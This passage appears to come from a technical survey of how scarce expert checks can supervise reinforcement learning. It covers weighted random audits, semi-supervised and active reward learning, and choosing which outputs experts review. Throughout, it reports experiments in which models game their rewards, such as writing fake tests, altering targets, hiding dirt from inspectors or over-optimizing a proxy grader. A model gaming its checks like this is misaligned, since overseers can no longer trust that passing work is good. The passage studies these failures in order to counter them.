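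The reward is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that each output's reward equals, on average, the score the expert would have given it. Without a cheap score, a is zero, so a checked output gets c/p and an unchecked one gets zero. The method comes from survey sampling, and evaluators use a similar correction to measure models with few expert labels.

The price is noise. The variance of the reward is

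(c − a)²(1 − p)/p,

so halving a small p roughly doubles it. The table shows this for a bad output that passes the cheap check (a = 1) but that an expert would fail (c = 0).

| Check rate | Reward if unchecked | Reward if checked | Average reward | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1 | −9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1 | −99 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | −999 | 0 | 31.6 |

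Only disagreement between the cheap check and the expert adds noise, so a better cheap check makes the signal less noisy. When p is small, the noise in an average over n outputs depends mainly on pn, the number of checks, so a hundred checks spread over 10,000 outputs are about as informative as a hundred over 1,000. The weighting also magnifies expert mistakes. At a 1% check rate, an expert who wrongly fails one good output gives it a reward of −99.

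Leaving out the weighting can make the checks useless. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems that it could pass by writing its own fake tests. A passing program earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5, and a cheating program caught by the real tests −2.5. With random checks on a third of passing programs, cheating still earned about 1.5 on average. It would have earned less than an honest failure only if more than half of passing programs were checked. In the last ten training steps, 46% to 56% of outputs were cheats, about the same as the 53% without checks.

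In a second task, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by changing the target. Li and colleagues tried the 1/p weighting on this task with a 28% check rate. A caught cheat received a reward of 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94, and cheating fell from about a quarter of outputs to less than 1% in all three runs. However, these models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with a similar number of checks targeted at prompts where few outputs had passed. Checking every passing output gave results within about two points of the targeted method. Since the weighted reward is designed to give the same average update as checking every passing output, Li and colleagues attribute the loss to noise and to how the checks were distributed.

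A common training step can also undo the weighting. Both of these tasks used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. Many versions then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. One very large penalty inflates that standard deviation, so in a group of eight the caught output scores about −2.5 however large the penalty was, and the other seven score about +0.35 each, including any uncaught cheats. In the one run that tested this step, cheating settled at 19%. Checking whole groups and applying the 1/p weight after the division can avoid the problem.

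### When failures are rare

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, one in 10,000 is a failure, and experts check a random 1%. Ten outputs fail. The chance that the experts check at least one of them is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

About nine times in ten, experts who review 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs will find nothing wrong. At two hours per output, the review takes one person roughly a year. For a 95% chance of checking at least one failure, they would have to review about 26,000 outputs, or 26% of the total.

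The 1/p weighting doesn't help experts find rare failures. In a batch with ten failures, each one an expert finds counts as 100, so the estimated total is usually zero, occasionally 100 and very rarely more. The average over many batches is right, but most updates contain no information about the failures, so finding them calls for a targeted search.

### How low the check rate can go

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, studied how many checks a learner needs when most of its feedback is misleading. In their simulation, a learner repeatedly chose among five actions in situations described by 20 numbers, and ten evaluators scored each choice. Two evaluators were honest, three reversed their scores in half of the situations, and five gave nearly everything top marks. Taking the median score made the learner do worse than simply trusting the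 feedback. The learner worked out when to trust each evaluator by using occasional audits, which revealed whether the chosen action was actually good.

It failed to learn this at audit rates below about 1%. Performance improved steeply as the rate rose to about 5%, then levelled off. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that auditing about one interaction in 20 is enough.

I wouldn't carry that number over to other settings. Their theory suggests that the audit rate needed depends on the length of the run. They bound the total loss from misplaced trust over T rounds by a term proportional to √(T/p), where p is the audit rate, or 1/√(pT) per round. The per-round bound depends on the number of audits, pT, so a longer run should get by with a lower rate. Over 5,000 rounds, the length they used to test how the method scales, 1% is 50 audits and 5% is 250. The simulation also makes the learner's task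 easier, because the evaluators never change their habits, a straight boundary separates the situations where they lie from those where they don't, and the audits are reliable. The evaluators also mislead so often that a few dozen audits will reveal it, unlike a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

Moya and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence, using a check that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer and training the model against the errors found raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, while auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. However, copying the hint is a single, very common error, so even a small sample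 would contain plenty of examples.

Wang and colleagues varied the rate in a more realistic setting, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer general requests. Two larger reward models stood in for the expert. An audited answer received their score in place of the proxy's, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it badly. The fine was larger when audits were rarer, which kept the expected fine constant. Judges compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model:

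| Random audit rate | Relative size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare audits with heavy fines barely helped. Wang and colleagues put this down partly to noise, since at 2% a few fined answers dominated each update. With audits at 5% but no fines, the model won 68.0%, so replacing the proxy's score on a few answers achieved little by itself. (Research on tax and accounting has long compared frequent audits with heavy penalties.)

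Li and colleagues reduced cheating further with fewer checks on the programming task. Targeted checks with a fixed penalty eliminated nearly all cheating when they covered 20% of passing programs, but not when they covered 10%. Random checks on 10% of whole groups, weighted by 1/p after dividing by the standard deviation, cut cheating to 0.8%, but in only one run.

None of these experiments used human experts, who would find it hard to do as many checks. Wang and colleagues' run produced about 307,000 answers, so auditing even 2% of them, which barely helped, took around 6,100 audits. At two hours each, those audits would take one expert about six years.

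## Reinforcement learning with few expert rewards

When experts audit 2% of a model's outputs, the other 98% go unread, but the model can still learn something from them. *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning* is the problem of learning from both the audited and the unaudited outputs. The model sees its true reward on only a few labeled *episodes* (an episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game or an answer to a prompt), but its goal is a high true reward on every episode.

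Christiano defined the problem in a 2016 essay, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, adopted much of the definition. Whether labels fall on random episodes or on requested ones, the learner has to economize on labels and on training time. One way to combine the two costs is to minimize

N + 1000F,

where N is the number of episodes and F the number of labels, so that one label costs as much as a thousand episodes.

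The simplest approach is to run an ordinary algorithm on the labeled episodes and discard the rest. If each label counts as 1,000 episodes, an algorithm that needs 10,000 labeled episodes uses the equivalent of about 10 million episodes. A method that needs 200,000 episodes but only 500 labels uses the equivalent of 700,000, about a fourteenth as much. The weight of 1,000 is an example; it should be 3,000 if an episode costs ten cents of computing and an expert review costs $300.

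### What unlabeled episodes add

A learner can train a model on the labeled episodes to predict the reward, then use it to estimate rewards for the unlabeled ones. It can also learn how its environment works from every episode, labeled or not, because that doesn't require a reward. For example, a robot can learn how doors open from any episode in which it touches one, and then needs labels only to learn whether people want the door open.

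The predictor still estimates the expert's judgment, but it can use easily observed signals as evidence, such as visible dirt in the example of the office-cleaning robot. Suppose experts inspect 20 offices with no visible dirt and find 19 of them clean. The predictor then gives a clean-looking office a reward of about 0.95. If the robot starts hiding dirt under a rug and experts find hidden messes in six of the next ten clean-looking offices, the estimate falls to 23/30, or about 0.77. If the predictor also has data on whether the robot lifted the rug, it can lower the reward only for episodes in which it did.

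*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes testing this idea on Atari games. The learner rarely receives its real score and has to learn that the number on the screen predicts it. In a harder version, the learner can change the number on the screen without changing the real score.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tested predicted rewards on four tasks for a simulated robot arm, with about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. In one version, they marked 181 to 371 episodes per task as successes without recording when the success occurred. The best reward models trained on these labels and the unlabeled episodes produced policies that, in several cases, performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Imitating the successful episodes reached a third to two thirds of the score from training on the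 true reward. Labeling each moment of an episode made good policies possible when successful examples were rare, but helped little when there were plenty.

Konyushkova and colleagues also found that the policies still performed well when the reward models were quite imperfect. That may depend on the policies having learned from fixed recordings. A language model that keeps writing new outputs has more opportunity to find the reward model's errors.

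### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, studied a learner that has to pay for each reward it wants to see. In the simplest case, it chooses among several options in each of n rounds. It always receives the reward but learns its size only by paying a query cost c. Compared with someone who always picks the best option and never pays, its expected loss is

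E[Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where μ* is the best option's average reward, Rₜ is the reward received in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the learner pays in that round and 0 otherwise.

The best plan is to query the expert for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth making in one round, it is worth even less in the next, because the learner has the same knowledge and less time to use the answer. This argument assumes that the options' average rewards stay fixed, so it doesn't justify ending expert review of a policy that is still changing.

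Deciding when to stop querying is harder, because a rule that looks only one step ahead again stops too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the leader. The learner keeps querying while the cost of that many queries is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the leader now.

When a learner tries a slightly worse option, it ordinarily loses only the small difference in reward. A learner that must query an expert for each reward it observes also incurs the full query cost each time. Its worst-case loss over n rounds therefore grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of √n. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

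When actions lead from one situation to another, some rewards are never worth asking an expert for. Every chess game begins from the same position, so learning that position's reward can't improve anyone's play. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives the example of a path that forks only near its end. The learner should query only at the fork, because it can't avoid the earlier steps. If the path forks at the start, every reward along both branches matters.

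Krueger and colleagues tested a rule that sets the number of queries for an action to kEV/c. E is the number of episodes left, V is the estimated gain per episode from knowing the action's reward, c is the query cost, and k sets how readily the learner queries. With k = 1, a gain of 0.02 per episode, 1,000 episodes left and a query cost of 2, the learner should make ten queries. For an unavoidable step, V is zero, so the learner makes none. The rule did well in an environment full of unavoidable steps, but it made too many queries in another. When the query cost was high in that second environment, never querying did remarkably well.

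These models leave out much of the difficulty of getting expert labels. They assume that the learner can always request a reward and will see it immediately. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by studying rewards that the learner can see only sometimes, or never. The learner may then have to plan how to reach states where someone can observe the result.

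### Human judgments of under 1% of behavior

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that predicted rewards could train much more complex behavior. While the policy trained, people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behavior and chose the better clip in each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

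With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In one game, the policy never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because the short clips were confusing. The method could also teach behavior for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

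The timing of the labels mattered a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the policy exploited this. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. They normally collected a batch of comparisons from an untrained policy, then kept collecting more throughout training at a decreasing rate.

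These judgments required no expertise and took three to five seconds each on average. Around 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that using even fewer labels would gain little. Reducing the number of labels matters much more with experts, because 5,500 comparisons at two hours each would take one person five and a half years of full-time work.

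### Updating the proxy with expert feedback

Ye and Benton adapted this approach to language models and expensive judgments. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Train the policy against a proxy, a language model that grades its outputs.
2. Stop when the policy starts to over-optimize.
3. Have the expert write feedback on a sample of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use the feedback to update the proxy, then resume training.

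On the story-writing task, the policy was the open model Qwen3-8B, which wrote about 1,000 words at a time. On the experiment-planning task, it was Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, which had to plan the best first experiment, lasting about a week, for a research proposal. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert on the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 on the plans. The stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored the output from 0 to 100.

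Ye and Benton report results as the *performance gap recovered*,

(S − S₀)/(S* − S₀),

where S is the expert's average score for the policy, S₀ is the baseline score and S* is the score after training on expert grades alone. If the baseline is 40 and full expert grading reaches 60, a method that reaches 56 recovers 80% of the gap.

The simplest way to update the proxy is to change its prompt, by adding either a grading guide based on the expert's feedback or examples of graded outputs. These methods recovered up to 35% of the gap on both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert grades than full expert grading for Qwen3-8B and 30 times fewer for Haiku 4.5. For Haiku 4.5, though, they generally did no better than a prompted proxy without expert feedback, so the 35% is weak evidence that the feedback helped.

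Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores worked much better:

| Policy and setting | Expert grades at the start | Grades added per cycle | Training steps per cycle | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Haiku 4.5, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
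| Haiku 4.5, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Qwen3-8B recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer grades than full expert grading, and all of it with 3 times fewer. Haiku 4.5 recovered all of it with 10 times fewer. In the ultra-light setting, the policy wrote 32,000 stories in each 500-step cycle, and the expert graded 1,500 new ones.

Fine-tuning the Qwen3-8B proxy on few examples made it agree less with the expert than before, and Ye and Benton estimate that it takes between 1,000 and 10,000 grades to get past this stage. A team with only a few hundred expert grades may therefore do better to put them in a prompt.

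The written critiques were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the expert's score, using as many grades as in the heavy setting, the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every cycle. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the two soon diverged again.

In another variant, the proxy read the expert's critique without the score and wrote its own assessments. Ye and Benton discarded those that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the proxy on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on full critiques and scores did with the same amount of data. If the result holds for human experts, they could write critiques and leave the scoring to the proxy. But a person takes longer to write a detailed critique than to give a score, and comparing methods by the number of grades ignores the extra time.

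Fresh feedback improved the proxy, but the improvement appeared only during training. Ye and Benton used the proxy from each successive cycle to train a new policy from scratch. On outputs from the original model, all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred training steps, the later proxies agreed better, and those from the second and third cycles recovered the full gap. The first proxy, which had learned only from the original model's outputs, did not. Experts should therefore save part of their time for outputs from partly trained policies, which contain the mistakes that training brings out.

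*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern on a standard benchmark for preference training. Over-optimization decreased as the reward model was retrained more times, though each round helped less than the one before. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Restarting from the original model was more robust but left less room for optimization.

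### The cost of knowing when to stop

Step 2 of the cycle also takes expert time. Ye and Benton's checks of 100 outputs can detect only fairly large declines. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two checks has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a drop of three points could easily be due to chance.

A team could instead track how well the proxy agrees with the expert. Ye and Benton measured how far above or below its average for the same prompt each grader scored an output, then correlated the two graders' results. The correlation usually fell during training, and it tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. However, measuring it cleanly took around 1,000 expert grades, and it was sometimes still positive while the expert's score was falling. Forecasts based on the two graders' rewards mostly predicted improvement even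 during such declines. Ye and Benton suggest this is because stories can get worse very suddenly, for instance by becoming incoherent or much too long.

The fine-tuning runs updated the proxy after a fixed number of steps. A fixed schedule saves the time experts would spend on checks, but a team still has to find a suitable interval, and training can continue past the peak before the next update.

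The savings are large, but these experiments don't establish how large they would be with people. They cover two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and runs on identical data still varied considerably. The expert was a language model, and its preferences are probably simpler than a person's and easier for another language model to learn. Even the smallest fine-tuning setting began with 3,000 grades, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes a story, or 6,000 hours (about three years of full-time work) at two hours a proof.

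### Which outputs to label and which to trust

Ye and Benton found that selecting outputs for high variance or disagreement didn't help. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. One possible reason is that disagreement doesn't reveal errors the graders share. If a proxy reliably overrates flowery prose, its grades for flowery stories will hardly vary.

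Wang, Lu and colleagues (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026) had more success on math problems. Their policies could request the correct answer to 20% of the problems. For the rest, training treated the policy's most common answer as correct, which needs no expert but rewards mistakes whenever most attempts make the same one. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

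| Correct answers bought | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, where the policy's answers varied most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, where a label would change training most | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, Wang and colleagues' full method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, and neither did labeling those on which the policy was least certain. The fourth row uses a measure of how much knowing the correct answer would change the update. Suppose that five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. If two of the other three are right, the measure is about 5.3. If all eight are wrong, it is 2.8, because the correct answer then gives every attempt the same reward, which leaves nothing to reinforce. If the majority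 is right, the measure is zero. A label is therefore most useful where the policy sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives a particular wrong one.

Calculating this measure requires buying the label, so the fourth row is only a reference point. The full method predicts the measure from features of the attempts, such as their length and how the answers are distributed. It also keeps the most common answer only where a small classifier rates it as reliable, and drops the remaining problems. Much of the gain seems to come from this filtering, since perfect knowledge of the measure improved the 8B model by only 4 points over random choice, compared with 8 for the full method. The simpler selection rules also did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the purchased answers than when they added the unfiltered free ones.

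*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with labels that were not chosen for their value. Adding 3,000 unlabeled math problems to 1,000 labeled ones raised accuracy by only 0.6 points when the policy's own confidence served as the reward. TRAPO measures how often the policy's attempts at a problem agree with its most common answer, and uses an unlabeled problem only if that share changes over training much as the share of correct attempts does on labeled problems. This raised the gain to 3.2 points. With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled problems, TRAPO beat training on 45,000 labeled ones on every benchmark. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also report that some configurations of *DE-Venus*, a toolkit that combines several such methods, beat full labeling with 10% of the labels.

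The savings will probably be smaller for tasks that need expert judgment than for these math problems. A program can use one correct answer to grade every attempt at a problem, but an expert's verdict on one proof doesn't show whether the next proof is valid. Labeling by the most common answer, which needs no expert, also requires short answers that a program can count, so it wouldn't work for a task like writing treatment plans, where eight attempts would have no most common answer.

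## Choosing which outputs experts should review

Choosing outputs by uncertainty helped Wang and colleagues little on math problems and didn't help Ye and Benton at all. Active selection can still work, but much depends on the kind of uncertainty a team looks for. A proxy's uncertainty about an output may come from having too few labels, in which case another label helps, or from the fact that experts would disagree about the output, which more labels won't change.

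### The main selection rules

Suppose a proxy predicts that an expert will prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. The *predictive entropy* of the verdict, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a binary prediction with probability p is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99, so a team that selects by entropy sends experts the pairs whose p is closest to 0.5.

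*Ensemble disagreement* requires several proxies that have learned slightly different things from the same labels. If member k of K predicts pₖ and the average prediction is p̄, the disagreement is the variance

(1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)².

*Expected information gain* is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ).

The subtracted term is the noise that would remain even if the team knew which ensemble member was right. Three pairs of answers and an ensemble of four members show the difference.

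| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The top two rows have the same entropy. In the top row, every member predicts that experts would split evenly, perhaps because the two answers are equally good, so the ensemble would learn nothing from a verdict. In the middle row, half of the members must be badly wrong. If the expert prefers A, the probability that the members predicting 0.9 are right rises from 50% to 90%.

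Some methods with "information gain" in their name don't subtract the noise. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, approximate the gain by p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.5, whatever the reason for the even odds. In their simulation of 100 items with hidden quality scores, the tournament using this approximation needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and the usual method with random pairs took more than 17,500 to overtake it. Each item had a single fixed score, so comparing two close items helped rank them. The tournament also has to wait for each round of verdicts before choosing the next pairs, which is slow when a verdict takes hours.

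*Experimental design* selects labels as a set. Suppose a proxy's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and x lists the differences between two answers' features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that one comparison then adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to an information matrix M, where p is the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred. The *D-optimality* criterion is to choose the comparisons that maximize log det M, which reduces overall uncertainty about the weights.

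Suppose a proxy scores proofs only on clarity and rigor. Experts have judged four pairs that differed by one unit of clarity and one pair that differed by one unit of rigor. In every pair, either proof was about equally likely to be preferred. Each clarity pair adds 0.25 to the clarity entry on the diagonal of M, and each rigor pair adds 0.25 to the rigor entry, so the entries are 1 and 0.25 and the determinant is 0.25. Another clarity pair would raise the determinant to 0.31, while another rigor pair would raise it to 0.5, so experts should review a rigor pair next.

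The choice of reviewer matters too. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together, using a number β that measures how closely each annotator's choices follow the true scores. Under that model, the information in a comparison is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first output. When p is close to one half, an annotator with twice the β supplies about four times as much information.

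*Diversity* rules keep experts from reviewing near-copies. The Core-Set method repeatedly picks the candidate farthest from its nearest labeled neighbor:

argmaxₓ minₛ distance(x, s),

where s runs over the labeled items. With a labeled item at 0 on a line and candidates at 1, 2, 3 and 9, it picks 9 and then 3. It covers the whole range of outputs, but it will also send experts to oddities that hardly matter.

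None of these rules accounts for the stakes, which also determine the value of information. The rules also don't always beat random sampling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared entropy, Core-Set and BADGE, a method that combines uncertainty with diversity, on detecting hate speech in TikTok content. All three stayed within 0.04 of random sampling on a measure of accuracy averaged over the course of labeling. Entropy had a slight edge in most comparisons, but none of the three was reliably better than random sampling.

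### A tenfold saving with simulated feedback

The largest reported savings come from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters by repeating these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 ensemble members predict the judge's choice in all 120 possible pairs of responses.
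3. The judge receives the pair with the highest variance in predicted choice, and picks the better response.
4. The 64 verdicts update the reward model and its ensemble, and then the policy.

The ensemble members are small networks that share the reward model's main body, so together they add well under 5% to its size. Each member includes a random component that training never changes. This makes the members disagree at first, and training on labels gradually brings their predictions together.

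One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them reveals almost nothing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning.

This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The offline baseline collected every label on the original model's responses before training the policy. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects both selection and online training, which keeps collecting labels on the current policy's responses.

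A separate online run isolates the effect of selection. Like the full method, it generated 16 responses per prompt and updated after every batch, but it sent the judge two responses chosen at random. It beat offline training but fell short of the full method, so selection helped. Asghari and colleagues plot all three curves but don't state how many labels selection alone saves. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise concludes that plain online training helps but doesn't match the full method.

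Even the gain from online training has several causes. The online methods trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas the offline method used random pairs. The online methods also added a small positive constant to each training signal, because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed.

In these experiments, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated all the feedback and also measured the final win rates. An expert would be less consistent, and might reject habits that the reward model scores highly.

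The paper's abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The curves predict that their method with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. The experiments used at most 200,000 labels, so the offline end of this comparison lies 5,000 times beyond the data.

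Earlier studies found similar results on a smaller scale. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble-like model to choose which responses to compare, and reached high performance with far fewer queries. They updated the reward model but not the language model. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in previous work at two- to fivefold.

### No consistent gain over random pairs

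Lee and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Their active rule chose the prompts for which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied score. The random version chose pairs uniformly, with the same number of labels.

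The experiments used four models of up to seven billion parameters, with judges ranging from small reward models to GPT-5. The table shows selected win rates against each model's starting version, averaged over three runs. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Task and judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
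| General instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

In the last row, average accuracy on standard benchmarks held steady under active selection but fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs, where some runs collapsed. In one collapse, the model gave only empty responses while the judge's win rate stayed above 70%. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile models, but their own results are mixed. With a weak judge on general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. With three runs per setting, one collapse can produce a difference that large.

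Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. This is a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels, but three extra minutes of computing hardly matter when an expert spends two hours on each label. The main objection to using active selection with experts is that it produced no consistent gain.

### Why the results differ

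The selection rules are probably the main reason. Asghari and colleagues looked for cases where the judge's choice was uncertain. Oh and colleagues looked for high entropy in the policy's writing, which can occur because a prompt allows many wordings, and then favored pairs with a large score difference, where the model already leans strongly one way. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 4 gives a probability p = 0.98 that the higher-scoring output is preferred. The variance of that choice, p(1 − p), is 0.018, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. The implied score also measures how far the policy has moved from its starting version, so at the first step every difference is zero and the ranking is arbitrary.

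Asghari and colleagues also labeled one pair of responses for every prompt, choosing only which responses to pair. The rule from Oh and colleagues selects prompts too, so it could neglect whole kinds of requests that random sampling would cover.

The training method may matter nearly as much. In Asghari and colleagues' pipeline, each label improves a reward model, which then scores 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts in the same step. A more informative label can therefore improve many updates, whereas DPO learns only from the labeled pair.

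The headline results differ partly because the baselines differ. Oh and colleagues' random version already trained online, so the fair comparison is with Asghari and colleagues' online run, not their tenfold figure. Model size explains little, since the models had seven and nine billion parameters. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that modern pretrained models have so little left to learn from preferences that selection can't add much, but this fits poorly with the gain in the nine-billion-parameter model. Neither study tried the other's selection rule, so how much each cause contributed is still a matter of judgment.

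Other positive results use uncertainty differently. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) rewards the policy for producing outputs in regions where past labels leave high uncertainty, and reports consistent gains over strong baselines. In *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (2026), a small model consults a larger one on selected cases and corrects its own answers. With the same number of queries, selective consultation raised the small model's accuracy score by 2.6 to 3.9 points, while random consultation changed it only modestly. In this setup, an expert's answer is useful if it fixes a mistake, even if the small model learns nothing from it.

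### Pairs with a large quality gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules in one pipeline. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote responses, a rule chose a pair, and a language model judged it. The study then used these preferences to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows six of the rules, with gains in percentage points over the untrained starting model.

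| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large model against small model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

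Rules that sought a large quality gap between two answers did best for fine-tuning. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection with 60,000, the basis for the paper's figure of one-sixth of the data. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels. Melikidze and colleagues think a wide gap shows DPO clearly what to do and what to avoid, whereas two strong answers teach it little.

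The DeltaQwen result in the bottom row complicates the case for using experts this way. In DeltaQwen, the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is always treated as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This produced the largest fine-tuning gain without any judgments, though much of the gain came from one benchmark, and the gain shrank under other training methods. Still, if a simple rule can predict the winner, an expert's verdict adds little, even when the pair is a useful training example, so expert time is better spent on pairs whose winner isn't obvious.

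The highest-uncertainty rule, InfoMax, resembles Asghari and colleagues' rule, but it did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and its small advantage in reward modeling was within the noise. One possible reason is how it measures uncertainty. Suppose one ensemble member scores two answers 3 and 2, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both members predict a 73% chance that the judge will prefer the first answer, so the variance in their predictions is zero. But InfoMax compares the highest plausible score for one answer with the lowest for the other, which would put the chance anywhere from 5% to 99%. It might therefore send an expert a pair on which the ensemble completely agrees.

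### How many labels a problem needs

D-optimality and similar criteria reduce uncertainty everywhere, including where it no longer affects the answer. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a team that wants to know only which answer is better in every pair. They assume that a pair's true score difference, or margin, is a weighted sum zᵀθ of its features z. If the estimated margin is m and its confidence interval extends a distance D on either side, their greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

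D − |m|.

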